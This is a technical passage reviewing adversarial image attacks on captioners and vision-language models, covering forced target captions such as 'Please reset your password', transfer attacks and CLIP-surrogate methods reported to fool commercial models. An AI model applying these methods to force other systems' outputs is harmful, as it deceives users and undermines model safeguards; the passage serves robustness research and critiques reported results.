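φ stands for the encoder up to the layer whose output goes to the decoder. Training repeats these steps:

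1. The generator turns a fixed set of random numbers into a perturbation, which the attacker scales by a factor ε and adds to the source image.
2. The encoder computes the features of the altered image and of the target image.
3. The attacker follows the gradient of the loss to improve the altered image, then subtracts the source image to get an improved perturbation.
4. The generator learns to produce something closer to the improved perturbation.

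The paper calls this arrangement a generative adversarial network (GAN), with the encoder as its discriminator. The discriminator in an ordinary GAN learns to tell generated images from real ones, whereas this pretrained encoder only measures how far apart two sets of features are.

Aafaq and colleagues trained the generator on images of one class and picked a single target image from another. Because the random numbers stay fixed, the trained generator should produce the same perturbation for every source image, apart from the clipping that keeps pixel values valid. Finding one perturbation that works for all the source images is harder than finding a separate one for each.

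They tested the attack on MSCOCO images with four values of ε:

| ε | Show-and-Tell, exact matches | Mean ℓ2 distortion | Show-Attend-and-Tell, exact matches | Mean ℓ2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31.9% | 1.76 | 39.3% | 4.53 |
| 0.1 | 47.7% | 2.95 | 49.7% | 4.44 |
| 0.2 | 55.6% | 4.84 | 57.2% | 5.84 |
| 0.3 | 64.1% | 6.56 | 66.7% | 10.65 |

The paper is inconsistent about two of these numbers. It gives the largest ε as 0.3 in some places and 0.25 in others. It also reports a 66.7% success rate on Show-and-Tell when comparing the attack with Chen and colleagues' classifier attacks. The correct figure is almost certainly 64.1%, because the comparison pairs the success rate for Show-Attend-and-Tell with the distortion for Show-and-Tell. The same group published a journal article, *Language Model Agnostic Gray-Box Adversarial Attack on Image Captioning* (2023), two years later.

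The mistake hardly affects the comparison, since 64.1% is still far above 22.4% and 34.5%. Distortion matters more, but at about the average distortion of Carlini and Wagner's attack (2.95 against 2.870), feature matching still succeeded 47.7% of the time, twice the rate of the classifier attack and under a much stricter criterion. The two groups used different images and chose their targets differently, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that an attacker should target the features instead of the label.

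Many of the failed captions were still close to the target. Aafaq and colleagues checked them for keywords that appeared both in the target caption and among a classifier's top three labels for the target image. About 94% of the failed captions contained at least one.

They also measured the damage to two simple captioners of their own, whose decoders differed only in memory size. The smaller one's CIDEr fell from 77.0 to 23.6 at the smallest ε and 10.1 at the largest. The other had four times as much memory, and its CIDEr fell from 67.9 to 18.8 at the smallest ε and 8.6 at the largest, so the extra capacity gave no protection.

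### Pushing the features away

An untargeted attack doesn't need a target photograph, only features that differ from the original ones. Lapid and Sipper (2023), in *I See Dead People*, attacked ViT-GPT2 in this way. They describe it as the most used captioner on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Its encoder is a vision transformer, and its decoder comes from the language model GPT-2. Their attack minimizes:

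cos(f(I), f(I + δ)) + 0.1 × ‖δ‖₂

The first term is the cosine similarity between the features before and after the attack, and the second penalizes distortion. A fixed budget also limits the change to each pixel value. In the targeted version, the first term becomes 1 minus the cosine similarity with a target photograph's features.

The captioner described the painting *American Gothic* as "A man and a woman posing for a picture". After the attack, the caption was "A table with a bunch of stuffed animals on top of it".

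Lapid and Sipper tested the attack on 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k, a captioning dataset similar to MSCOCO, after removing images that the model had captioned badly. They used CLIP to measure how well the captions fitted the images:

| Budget | Untargeted attack, before | After | Targeted attack, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.273 | 0.166 | 0.261 | 0.161 |
| 0.1 | 0.314 | 0.155 | 0.329 | 0.167 |
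| 0.2 | 0.279 | 0.182 | 0.301 | 0.228 |
| 0.3 | 0.364 | 0.189 | 0.286 | 0.134 |

The score fell in every test, but larger budgets didn't reliably lower it further. Lapid and Sipper suggest that visible distortions may make the model "more cautious" about wrong descriptions. A simpler explanation is that the groups of images were probably not comparable. The scores before the attack should hardly depend on the budget, yet they range from 0.273 to 0.364 in the untargeted tests. With 1,000 images and a standard deviation of about 0.03, chance would move the average by only about 0.001.

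The scores for the targeted attack show that the captions no longer fitted the original images, but they don't show how often the captions matched the target. Lapid and Sipper say that the model often produced the exact target caption, but they give no rate. The perturbation budgets are also large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest budget allows changes of about 13 brightness steps, while Schlarmann and Hein severely degraded a vision-language model's performance with changes of only one step.

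The altered images also fooled the copy of ViT-GPT2 that Hugging Face runs on its own servers, which produced the same captions as the copy on Lapid and Sipper's computer. Knowing the encoder was enough to attack a service whose setup they hadn't seen, although it ran the same captioner.

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) attacks several open vision-language models through their image encoders, by aligning an image's encoder features with those of a target. It recommends this approach mainly because an attack that leaves out the language model is faster and takes less compute.

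### What the attacker loses without the decoder

An attacker with access only to the image encoder can't target a specific sentence directly. They have to find a photograph that the captioner would describe in the desired words, without being able to check the caption. This is easy for "a dog on a couch" but hard for "Please reset your password". *Ask, Attend, Attack*, a 2024 paper on black-box attacks, criticizes gray-box methods for a "semantic loss" that limits how well they reach their targets.

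The attacks that lengthen captions show a similar limit. They lower the probability of the stop symbol, which only the decoder computes. An attacker who matches the features of an ordinary photograph would normally get a caption of ordinary length.

A change in the features may also have little effect on the output, because it still has to pass through the projector, which connects the encoder to the language model, and then through the language model itself. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) makes this point about attackers who have only a surrogate such as CLIP, but it also holds when the attacker knows the exact encoder.

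### Is the encoder the weak part?

Every attack on the image has to change the features, so the success of encoder-only attacks doesn't prove that the encoder is the weak part. The encoder is the weak part if it turns a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the features, but if the change in the features is also tiny, the weak part is the decoder, because it produces a different caption from nearly the same features.

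In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik and colleagues measured how much an attack changed the image features. They attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, which joins a CLIP encoder to the language model Vicuna-7B, using gradients through the whole model. Just before the language model, the features of attacked images had an average cosine similarity of only 0.53 with those of the clean images. Adding random noise to the attacked images raised this to 0.71 and improved the captions. The attack had therefore changed the features substantially, even though it could have exploited the language model instead.

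Malik and colleagues also replaced the encoder. With the standard CLIP encoder, an APGD attack with a budget of 4/255 lowered CIDEr on 500 MSCOCO images from 121.30 to 12.86. With an encoder of the same size trained to resist perturbations, the same attack lowered it only from 120.31 to 102.26. The language model was retrained with each encoder, but without special training against attacks. The two versions were therefore not identical, but that seems unlikely to explain a difference of almost 90 points.

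They then tried keeping the standard CLIP encoder and training the projector and language model on attacked images instead. CIDEr fell to 77.38 on clean images and 4.12 under the same attack. The language model apparently couldn't learn to recover the right description from such badly altered features.

Together these experiments are strong evidence that the encoder is the main weakness in LLaVA. The evidence for older captioners is less direct. Xu, Wu and colleagues had found Show-and-Tell far harder to control than Show-Attend-and-Tell, and attributed this to how the image enters the decoder. When Aafaq and colleagues used feature matching, the two captioners differed by less than eight percentage points at every setting. They argue that the earlier gap came from the difficulty of passing gradients back through Show-and-Tell's decoder, a step their attack avoids. If so, that decoder makes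 the attack harder to compute but offers little protection once the image features are wrong.

The decoder still makes some difference. Show-and-Fool's higher success rate and much fainter noise suggest that some small changes in the features affect the caption more than others, and that an attacker needs the decoder to find them. In LLaVA, training the projector and language model on attacked images helped slightly once the encoder was robust. Under Malik and colleagues' strongest attack, with a budget of 8/255, it raised CIDEr on MSCOCO from 53.14 to 56.16.

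## Are captioners built on large language models harder to fool?

Replacing the small decoder of older captioners with a large language model has not made them hard to attack. Schlarmann and Hein made the first measurements on MSCOCO in 2023, when they attacked OpenFlamingo. Changing each pixel value by at most one brightness step cut the average CIDEr score of the model's captions from 84.01 to 9.59. They could also often force the model to write a chosen sentence, though this took much more computation.

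There were reasons to expect these captioners to be harder to fool. A CLIP encoder's features cover far more than the 1,000 classes of an ImageNet classifier, and a large language model is better than a small decoder at distinguishing plausible sentences from implausible ones. The prompt also contains text that the attacker can't alter, and sometimes example images with correct captions. Any of these might steer the output back toward a plausible caption, though it can still be false.

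### The two objectives

The prompt and the example images add new terms to the loss. Schlarmann and Hein write q for the image the model has to caption, c for the example images and z for all the text in the prompt. For a sentence y made of tokens y₁, y₂, and so on, the loss is:

loss(y) = −Σ_l log p(y_l | y₁, …, y_{l−1}, z, q + δ_q, c + δ_c)

As with older captioners, an untargeted attacker maximizes this loss for a human caption, and a targeted attacker minimizes it for the chosen sentence. Both have to respect the same limits:

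‖δ_q‖∞ ≤ ε_q and ‖δ_c‖∞ ≤ ε_c

If an attacker can alter only the captioned image, ε_c = 0. The loss includes the prompt z, so a white-box attacker knows the prompt and can choose a perturbation that works with it.

### What one brightness step can do

Schlarmann and Hein ran 500 steps of APGD on each of 1,000 MSCOCO images. With no example images in the prompt, the results were:

| Budget | CIDEr after untargeted attack | Success, "Please reset your password" | Success, "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" |
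|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.01 | – | – |
| 1/255 | 9.59 | 51.66% | 4.00% |
| 4/255 | 1.69 | 100% | 83.80% |

At 4/255, the captions scored below the 3.01 that Schlarmann and Hein got by shuffling human captions among the images. The attack was about as effective on Flickr30k, where it lowered CIDEr from 59.57 to 7.45 at 1/255. Schlarmann and Hein had also attacked an earlier version of OpenFlamingo, built on a different language model, LLaMA, and found it similarly vulnerable.

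At a perturbation size of 1/255, a photograph of elephants standing in a line was captioned as a kitten peeking through something, and one of a plane taking off was captioned "Abe Vigoda watching the Super Bowl". An older captioner trained only on MSCOCO would have been very unlikely to produce the second caption, because MSCOCO's training captions leave out proper names.

The longer target was much harder to force at 1/255, and its length may not be the only reason. If every word had the same independent chance of coming out right, doubling the target from four words to eight would lower the success rate from 51.66% to about 27%. The actual rate was 4%. Words aren't independent, so this estimate is rough, but some sentences are probably harder to force than others of the same length.

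To check how much of the perturbation the attack needs, Schlarmann and Hein also removed the smallest 40% of the changes in each image. CIDEr rose only to 24.99 at 1/255 and 3.65 at 4/255, so the captions were still very poor. The targeted attack also remained strong at 4/255, but at 1/255 it needed more of the perturbation. An attack that forces an exact sentence with very faint changes therefore seems more fragile than one that only ruins the caption.

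### Ruining a caption is quick, choosing one is slow

The number of steps matters far more for targeted attacks. Schlarmann and Hein varied it on 100 MSCOCO images, with a budget of 1/255 and no example images:

| APGD steps | CIDEr after untargeted attack | Success of targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.88 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.57 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.31 | 69% |
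| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83% |

In the main test, ten attack steps cut the model's CIDEr score to less than half its score on clean images. Ten steps never produced the target sentence, though, and raising the success rate from 56% to 83% took ten times as many steps.

An untargeted attacker can change the caption in any way that makes it less accurate, while a targeted attacker has to find a perturbation that makes every token of one sentence more likely than any alternative. The two columns also measure progress differently. CIDEr falls a little whenever a caption gets somewhat worse, but the success rate stays at 0% until the whole target appears, even if the attack has already made the target far more likely.

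Every step requires a forward and a backward pass through a model with 9 billion parameters, so Schlarmann and Hein could run only 500 steps in their main tests. They expected more steps to raise the success rates, and used 5,000 for their example pictures. The 4% success rate for the vaccination sentence therefore partly reflects their limited computing power.

Malik and colleagues ran a longer attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B in their 2026 study. They used 10,000 steps of APGD on 25 MSCOCO images with three target captions each, and the success rate approached 100% at perturbation limits of 4/255 and 8/255. Seventy-five attacks are a small sample, but the result suggests that running more steps overcomes much of the difficulty.

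These figures also allow a rough comparison with older captioners. The smallest limit, 1/255, allows an ℓ2 distortion of at most about 1.5 in a 224 × 224 picture. Show-and-Fool forced complete captions 95.8% of the time with an average distortion of about 1.1 on the same scale. At the 1/255 limit, attacks on OpenFlamingo succeeded 83% of the time after 5,000 steps, the most that Show-and-Fool used on an image. The OpenFlamingo target had only four words but, unlike Show-and-Fool's targets, did not describe a photograph. The language model may have made the attack slightly harder at this limit, but the targets are too different to be sure.

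### Stronger untargeted attacks

An attack that makes one human caption less likely may leave other correct captions likely. Malik and colleagues address this with APGD-Ensemble, which runs APGD in stages. They first attack each image using several of its human captions and set aside the images whose scores fall below a threshold. They then attack the remaining images with more precise arithmetic, which takes more computation but gives more accurate gradients.

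At a budget of 8/255, a single APGD run lowered LLaVA's CIDEr score to 6.34, and the staged attack lowered it to 1.63. Both scores are so low that the difference hardly matters for this model, but it matters more when testing defenses. A defense that only interferes with one attack run may look effective until someone repeats the attack with another caption.

### Do example images help?

Four example images raised OpenFlamingo's clean CIDEr score from 84.01 to 94.56. Schlarmann and Hein then tested an attacker who could alter only the captioned image and one who could alter the examples too. At 1/255, the results were:

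| Example images | Images the attacker alters | CIDEr after untargeted attack | Success, password sentence | Success, vaccination sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Captioned image | 9.59 | 51.66% | 4.00% |
| Four | Captioned image only | 11.30 | 53.20% | 4.3% |
| Four | All five images | 11.09 | 86.00% | 23.20% |

Untouched examples gave almost no protection. They raised CIDEr by less than two points after an untargeted attack, and the targeted attacks succeeded slightly more often with them than without examples.

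Altering the examples too made targeted attacks much more effective, probably because the attacker had five times as many pixel values to adjust. It barely helped the untargeted attack, which had already destroyed most of the caption's accuracy by altering one image. An attacker who publishes a single doctored picture normally can't change the examples in a stranger's prompt, so the second row is the realistic case. The third row applies if the user also collects the examples from a source the attacker controls.

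### Does the prompt protect the caption?

Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, argued that extra text in the prompt makes vision-language models more robust. They computed their attacks using only the image encoder, not the language model. In their captioning test, the attack moved an image's CLIP features away from the average features of its five human captions.

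They scored the new captions by retrieval. A text encoder compared each generated caption with all the human captions in the test, and the caption counted as correct if the closest one belonged to the right image. This is a demanding test, because a good caption of a man on a surfboard may be closer to the captions of some other surfing photograph. The shares of correct captions were:

| Model | Clean images | PGD, 8/255 | APGD, 8/255 | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
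|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.58% | 13.1% | 15.7% | 32.96% |
| BLIP-2 | 32.34% | 1.4% | 4.52% | 23.12% |
| InstructBLIP | 37.82% | 1.9% | 5.56% | 27.44% |

The prompt here was a plain request for a short description, and it didn't protect the captions from PGD or APGD. Carlini and Wagner's attack damaged them much less, although it had reduced the accuracy of LLaVA's encoder on a matching task from 63.32% to 13.86%. That attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error in the encoder, which may be too small to alter the caption.

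PGD did less damage when LLaVA answered questions about an image. On VQA V2, a large set of questions about photographs, the attack lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 78.43% to 64.38%. Cui and colleagues found that it did more damage to answers about the main object, such as its color, than to answers about other parts of the scene. In one example, they attacked the caption "a photo of a sheep", and LLaVA gave wrong answers about the sheep but correct answers about other things.

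This is not very reassuring for captioning, since a caption mainly describes the objects that the attack targets. It also doesn't show that asking the model questions protects it, because the attack wasn't designed to change the answers. When Schlarmann and Hein did target the answers, an attack with a budget of 1/255 lowered OpenFlamingo's accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, from 34.72% to 1.92%.

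Cui and colleagues tested the effect of added context directly, but on classification instead of captioning. They asked each model to name the main object in an MSCOCO image, with and without a one-sentence description of an object in the prompt. Under a PGD attack at 8/255, BLIP-2's accuracy rose from 28.64% without the description to 87.54% with it.

However, the prompt always described the correct object, so it nearly gave away the answer. APGD with a much larger perturbation budget of 0.2, or about 51 brightness steps, lowered the encoder's accuracy to 0.01%. BLIP-2 with the description still named the right object 98.43% of the time, slightly more often than on clean images. Cui and colleagues suggest that the models were relying on the description alone.

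They also tried a version that doesn't require knowing the answer. For each image, they picked 20 possible objects, including the right one, and asked LLaVA about each one separately, with a description of that object in the prompt. They took the object with the highest confidence as the answer. Under PGD, accuracy was 65.30%, compared with 48.25% for the plain question. Part of the gain may come from having only 20 objects to choose from. The method also needs a fixed list of answers, which a captioner doesn't have.

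Malik and colleagues later tested prompts that a user could add to any captioning request. Two warned LLaVA that the image might be, or certainly was, adversarially altered. Two others put a random string or a random sentence before the request. Earlier work had found that such changes helped against a single run of APGD, but against the staged attack at 8/255 they brought only marginal gains for LLaVA with its standard encoder, averaged over MSCOCO and Flickr30k.

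A warning may make the model's captions more cautious, but it can't restore information the encoder has lost. The model still has to describe the picture from the same corrupted features.

### A puzzling failure on Qwen2.5-VL

OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5 date from 2023, and newer open models have different encoders and more training. One experiment seems to show that a newer model resists targeted attacks. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered 200 MSCOCO images to try to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B write "A coconut." They used a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times what Schlarmann and Hein needed for a 100% success rate with their password sentence.

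The attack had two stages of 500 steps each. The first used the image encoder without a text prompt, and the second used the whole model with the captioning prompt. The model never produced the exact target. In 38 cases, the first-stage loss fell below 0.5 and "coconut" appeared in the caption.

Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the language model determines whether an attack succeeds. They report that, after the word "A", the token for "coconut" ranked 3,488th of 152,064 for every image, attacked or not. They call this a constant of the architecture that the perturbation can't change.

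A measurement error is a more likely explanation. The 200 photographs show subjects as different as trucks and birds, and a model that uses the image should assign "coconut" a higher probability after "A" for some of them than for others. An identical rank suggests that the image did not affect the recorded number.

The rank also conflicts with their claim that the attack drove the loss for the target caption to near zero. A token in 3,488th place can have a probability of at most 1/3,488, because 3,487 other tokens are at least as likely. Its negative log probability is therefore at least about 8.2. Even if the other two tokens in the target are certain, the average loss over all three can't be lower than about 2.7.

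They also tracked the rank of "coconut" through the layers of the language model. For images that resisted the attack, the word ranked higher in the early layers than it did for clean images, but lower in the final layers. This could mean that the language model suppresses the false signal. But the analysis is correlational and covers only one model and one target. That explanation also fits poorly with the experiments on LLaVA, in which changing the encoder made by far the largest difference.

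An attack on Qwen2.5-VL may also fail for a technical reason. Robustness tests need gradients that reach the pixels, and *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the model's standard image processor contains operations that block them. The paper's solution was to replace resizing and the other preparation steps with equivalent ones that let gradients through, use these to craft the perturbation, and then test the finished image with the original processor.

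Other white-box attacks have worked well on the same family of models. LingoLoop used gradients to make Qwen2.5-VL-3B write almost up to its length limit on MSCOCO images. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) compared untargeted attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Qwen's descriptions changed the most and Gemma's the least. The attack budgets ranged from 0.002 to 0.005, or about 0.5 to 1.3 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

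Ramanaik and colleagues' own attack changes the features inside the model instead of lowering the probability of a caption. Each layer multiplies its input by matrices that strengthen it in some directions and almost erase it in others. The attack pushes the altered image's features away from the original's and toward directions that the next matrix almost erases, so information about the picture is lost. It beat six other attacks on all three models, including one that used the ordinary caption loss. The researchers link Qwen's weakness to its larger share of these nearly erased directions, but three models are too few to establish this.

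The experiments used 100 ImageNet images, not MSCOCO, and compared the model's description of each attacked image with its own description of the clean image. The results therefore measure how much the descriptions changed, not whether they were wrong. They still make it hard to believe that Qwen2.5-VL is generally robust. Because the attack was untargeted, they can't show how easily an attacker could make the model write a chosen sentence.

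### Does an attack in one language work in others?

A vision-language model can caption the same picture in several languages, so an attack that ruins the English caption might leave the French one correct. Malik and colleagues tested this on PALO and PARROT, two open models related to LLaVA. PALO covers 10 languages and PARROT covers 6, but because some overlap, the two cover 12 in total.

They took 500 MSCOCO images and translated one human caption of each into all 12 languages. For each image and each language a model covered, they ran 100 steps of APGD with a budget of 8/255 to make the caption in that language unlikely. They then asked the model to caption the altered image in each of its languages and had GPT-4.1 Nano score the results.

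An attack in any one language damaged the captions in all the others, even if the models had learned that language less well. For example, images altered using Bengali captions also got worse captions in English and French.

This is unsurprising given the models' design. Both use a CLIP encoder, which processes the picture independently of the prompt's language. If the attack corrupts the image features, the language model receives the same corrupted features whatever the language. Asking for a second caption in another language is therefore a poor way to check the first.

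The attack language still had some effect. Attacks using English captions lowered the CIDEr score of the English outputs the most, and attacks using Chinese captions also did considerable damage. Attacks using languages with less training data were less effective. This may be because a model that is weak in a language assigns less meaningful probabilities to captions in that language, so the gradient reflects the picture's content less accurately. English also had an advantage in this comparison because the attack and the score used the same language.

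With longer descriptions, the differences between attack languages mostly disappeared for PALO but not for PARROT. Malik and colleagues suggest that a longer text gives the attack more words to work on. The wrong descriptions could also be long and detailed. In a Chinese example, the model described a man holding a blue shirt at the back of a yellow taxi. After the attack, it described a smiling elderly woman in an orange dress riding a bicycle on the trunk of a Ford Explorer.

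PALO and PARROT both learned most of their languages late, from translated instructions. Qwen3-VL had multilingual training at every stage, but Malik and colleagues did not include it in the gradient attacks. More thorough multilingual training might improve captions of clean images in the weaker languages, but it would not by itself stop one altered image from misleading the model in every language.

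## What can an attacker do without access to the model?

A black-box attacker can craft adversarial images on a surrogate model and transfer them to the captioner, or query the captioner and use its outputs to guide the attack. Early work tested transfer between captioners of similar design. The attacks that now fool commercial vision-language models also rely on transfer, but they use CLIP encoders as surrogates instead of captioners.

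### Transfer from one captioner to another

Chen, Zhang and colleagues made adversarial images using Show-and-Tell, then tested them on Show-Attend-and-Tell, keeping only images that had produced the exact target caption on the first model. This was a fairly easy test of transfer because both captioners had an Inception-v3 encoder and were trained on the same MSCOCO images, though fine-tuning had given the two encoders different parameters.

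To help the images transfer, they increased the weight c and the margin m in Show-and-Fool's loss. With a larger margin, a target word may still win on a model that responds to the image somewhat differently. The table compares Show-Attend-and-Tell's new captions with the targets and with its captions for the unaltered images:

| Margin | c | Mean ℓ2 distortion | BLEU-4 against the target | BLEU-4 against the original caption |
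|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.268 | 0.109 | 0.203 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.474 | 0.198 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10.952 | 0.240 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 21.778 | 0.245 | 0.066 |

Chen, Zhang and colleagues call the images highly transferable. The two models' captions for unaltered images agree with a BLEU-4 of 0.352, which is the realistic ceiling, and the score of 0.245 is 70% of that.

At the strongest setting, the new captions scored 0.066 against the original ones, which is roughly what unrelated captions might score. If 0.066 is the floor and 0.352 the ceiling, the attack covered 63% of the range. The same calculation gives 63% for BLEU-1 and 64% for METEOR. The target's meaning therefore often carried over, but "highly transferable" is a generous description when the two models are so similar.

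The strongest setting also required about ten times Show-and-Fool's usual distortion of 2.213. Spread evenly over the image, this would change each color value by about five brightness steps instead of half a step. Most of the extra distortion achieved little, since BLEU-4 against the target was already 0.198 at twice the usual distortion, with a margin of 1 and c at 1,000.

Xu, Wu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They tested transfer in both directions between each pair of Show-and-Tell, Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST, and counted a success only when the second captioner produced the exact target. The highest success rate was 2.34%, from Show-Attend-and-Tell to SCST. None of the other five directions exceeded 0.23%.

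Part of the disagreement comes from the criterion. As Xu, Wu and colleagues note, two captioners are likely to describe even an unaltered image differently, so exact matches should be rare however well an attack transfers. But their partial-match scores were also low. Precision, the share of words in the right position, was about 18% in most directions and at most 30%. The 18% may be little better than chance, because many MSCOCO captions begin with "A" or "A man", so even unrelated captions would have some words in the same positions.

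Their attacks used the same distortion penalty as in the white-box tests, with no setting chosen to encourage transfer. At Chen, Zhang and colleagues' weakest setting, the new captions were also closer to the originals than to the targets. An image that barely fools one captioner therefore seems unlikely to make another produce a similar caption.

### Learning perturbations that transfer

An attack on a single image can exploit quirks of the model it runs on, so it may not work on another model. *Learning Transferable Perturbations for Image Captioning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tries to avoid this by training a generator on 6,000 images from Flickr8k, a small captioning dataset. The generator produces a perturbation for a given image in one pass, using patterns that worked on many images.

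The attack is untargeted and uses Show-Attend-and-Tell as its surrogate. Its loss has three parts. The first pushes the altered image's features away from those of the original image, and the second makes the correct caption less likely. The third moves the altered image away from its correct caption in a shared feature space, where two extra networks place matching images and captions close together.

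Wu and colleagues tested the generator on five captioners trained on MSCOCO, none of which it had seen. With a budget of 16/255, CIDEr fell by between 33% and 43%. They also compared several attacks on one of these captioners:

| Attack, budget 16/255 | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| None | 117.2 |
| Random noise | 115.5 |
| I-FGSM (repeated gradient steps) | 94.2 |
| Show-and-Fool | 88.7 |
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 87.8 |
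| Learned generator | 73.5 |

A single gradient step transferred better than repeated steps, although repeated steps are usually stronger in a white-box attack. This supports the idea that extra optimization fits the perturbation more closely to the surrogate. The generator took half a second per image, compared with 44 seconds for Show-and-Fool.

A CIDEr of 73.5 is far above the score of about 3 for captions of random MSCOCO images, so many captions must have remained at least partly correct. In another test, a budget of 8/255 lowered CIDEr only from 102.1 to 92.5, while 32/255 lowered it to 10.4. Wu and colleagues label this test black-box, but its scores at 16/255 are identical to those for Show-Attend-and-Tell trained on MSCOCO. The attacker therefore probably knew the captioner's architecture, though not its training data.

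Wu and colleagues also fooled a commercial captioning service from Tencent, a Chinese technology company. The service described a puppy on the grass as a man standing on a path in the woods. The paper shows only this one example, which is not enough to tell how often the attack works.

### Searching with queries

Querying avoids the problem of transfer, because the attacker can see how the captioner itself responds. Li, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *AICAttack*, combined queries with some help from another model:

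1. A captioner with attention, such as Show-Attend-and-Tell, describes the image. The attack adds up its attention weights over all the words to make a single map of the picture.
2. The half of the pixels with the highest weights becomes the candidate region.
3. The attack makes a group of altered images. Each one changes some pixels in the region by at most 50 brightness steps. Li, Ni and colleagues changed 500 pixels for Show-Attend-and-Tell and 1,000 for BLIP, which takes larger images.
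4. The captioner under attack describes every altered image, and the attack scores each caption with BLEU.
5. The attack combines altered images to make new ones, keeps those that lower BLEU, and repeats the process about five times.

The last step is called differential evolution. It picks three altered images a, b and c at random and combines them:

new image = a + 0.5 × (b − c)

If the three images change a pixel's red value by +10, +30 and −10, the new image changes it by 10 + 0.5 × (30 − (−10)), or +30. The same rule adjusts the positions of the pixels. No step requires a gradient from the captioner under attack.

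Li, Ni and colleagues report how much each attack lowered BLEU-1 on MSCOCO images. The clean scores were 0.718 for Show-Attend-and-Tell and 0.731 for BLIP:

| Attack | Fall in BLEU-1, Show-Attend-and-Tell | Fall in BLEU-1, BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| AICAttack | 0.127 | 0.060 |
| Pixels chosen at random | 0.125 | 0.059 |
| Pixels chosen separately for each word | 0.117 | 0.066 |
| GEM | 0.120 | 0.051 |
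| Show-and-Fool | 0.119 | 0.054 |
| One pixel | 0.009 | 0.005 |

Choosing the pixels at random worked almost as well as using the attention map, which is supposed to be the main innovation. The map made a larger difference on BLIP, where the BLEU-2 score fell by 0.104 with it and 0.073 without it. Even so, most of the damage doesn't depend on the map.

AICAttack appears to beat two white-box attacks even though it has so little information, probably because the white-box attacks ran badly. In Xu, Wu and colleagues' tests, GEM forced Show-Attend-and-Tell to produce the exact target caption more than 99% of the time. Captions of unrelated photographs should lower BLEU-1 by much more than 0.120. Aafaq and colleagues' strongest attack lowered it by 0.224.

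Li, Ni and colleagues compared differential evolution with PGD, and PGD lowered BLIP's BLEU-1 by only 0.019. They describe PGD's loss as the decrease in BLEU, but BLEU doesn't change smoothly with the pixels, so it gives PGD no useful gradient.

BLIP's low clean score is another reason for doubt. Its BLEU-4 was 26.6, barely above the 25.0 of Show-Attend-and-Tell, a captioner seven years older. BLIP's paper reports about 40 on MSCOCO, and the five captioners that Wu and colleagues attacked scored between 31.3 and 37.4. Li, Ni and colleagues may have used fewer reference captions or a poorly configured copy of the model, either of which would make the drop in score hard to compare with results from other papers.

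A more serious problem with the retraining test is that the attack lowered scores far more there than in the main test. Li, Ni and colleagues added up to 5,000 attacked images to the training data of Show-Attend-and-Tell and concluded that this made the model more robust. They report that the attack lowered BLEU-1 by 59.124 points before retraining and 56.731 points afterwards, but the same attack lowered it by only 12.7 points in the main test.

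Simple subtraction suggests what happened. The clean BLEU-1 in the retraining test was 71.824, and 71.824 − 12.7 is exactly 59.124. For BLEU-2, the clean score of 50.381 minus the main test's fall of 18.8 is 31.581, which is also exactly the reported fall. The published "falls" are therefore probably the scores that remained after the attack. (BLEU-4 is off by 0.4, perhaps because of a typing error.)

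If this is right, the conclusion should be reversed. Retraining lowered the score under attack from 59.1 to 56.7 and hardly changed the clean score, so the captioner became slightly less robust. Li, Ni and colleagues trained only the decoder and kept a standard encoder, so the features of attacked images would be as distorted as before.

### Matching features on CLIP surrogates

Attacks on commercial vision-language models mostly do without queries. The attacker picks a target photograph and gives the source image similar features, as in the attacks on a known encoder, but uses public encoders as stand-ins for the unknown one. The hope is that encoders trained on large collections of images and text respond to similar things. With J surrogate encoders f₁, …, f_J, the attacker maximizes:

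(1/J) × Σ_j cos(f_j(I + δ), f_j(I_target)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) credits AttackVLM, a 2023 attack by Yunqing Zhao and others, with starting this line of work. AttackVLM used CLIP and BLIP as surrogates and worked better when it matched a target image's features than when it matched a target text's.

AttackVLM's successes were on open models such as LLaVA, whose encoder is itself a version of CLIP. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026), a paper on detecting and countering such attacks, classifies it as an attack with access to the encoder. When Li, Zhao and colleagues tested it on commercial models, it succeeded on at most 2% of images.

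AnyAttack (2025) trains a generator to produce the perturbations, using a large collection of images. It needs no labels, because any image can serve as a target for any other. Li, Zhao and colleagues measured its success rates at 42% on GPT-4o, 48% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 23% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but found a noticeable, template-like pattern in its images.

Their own method, M-Attack, raised these rates to 95%, 78% and 29% with the same budget of 16/255. It adds random cropping to the formula above and uses three versions of CLIP as surrogates.

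### Why cropping and several surrogates help

Li, Zhao and colleagues found that the perturbations in failed attacks looked like uniform noise, with few recognizable details. The commercial models often detected something unusual but couldn't interpret it, and described the image as "blurry" or "abstract". Gemini 2.0 gave such vague descriptions in 45% to 76% of the failures, depending on the attack.

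At each of 300 steps, M-Attack therefore crops a random area covering between 50% and 100% of the altered image, enlarges it to full size, and adjusts it so that the surrogates' features for the crop move toward those of the target. A pattern that works only when every pixel is in its usual place soon stops helping, so the attack favors details that resemble the target at several positions and sizes. Because the crops overlap, it can build up these details over many steps.

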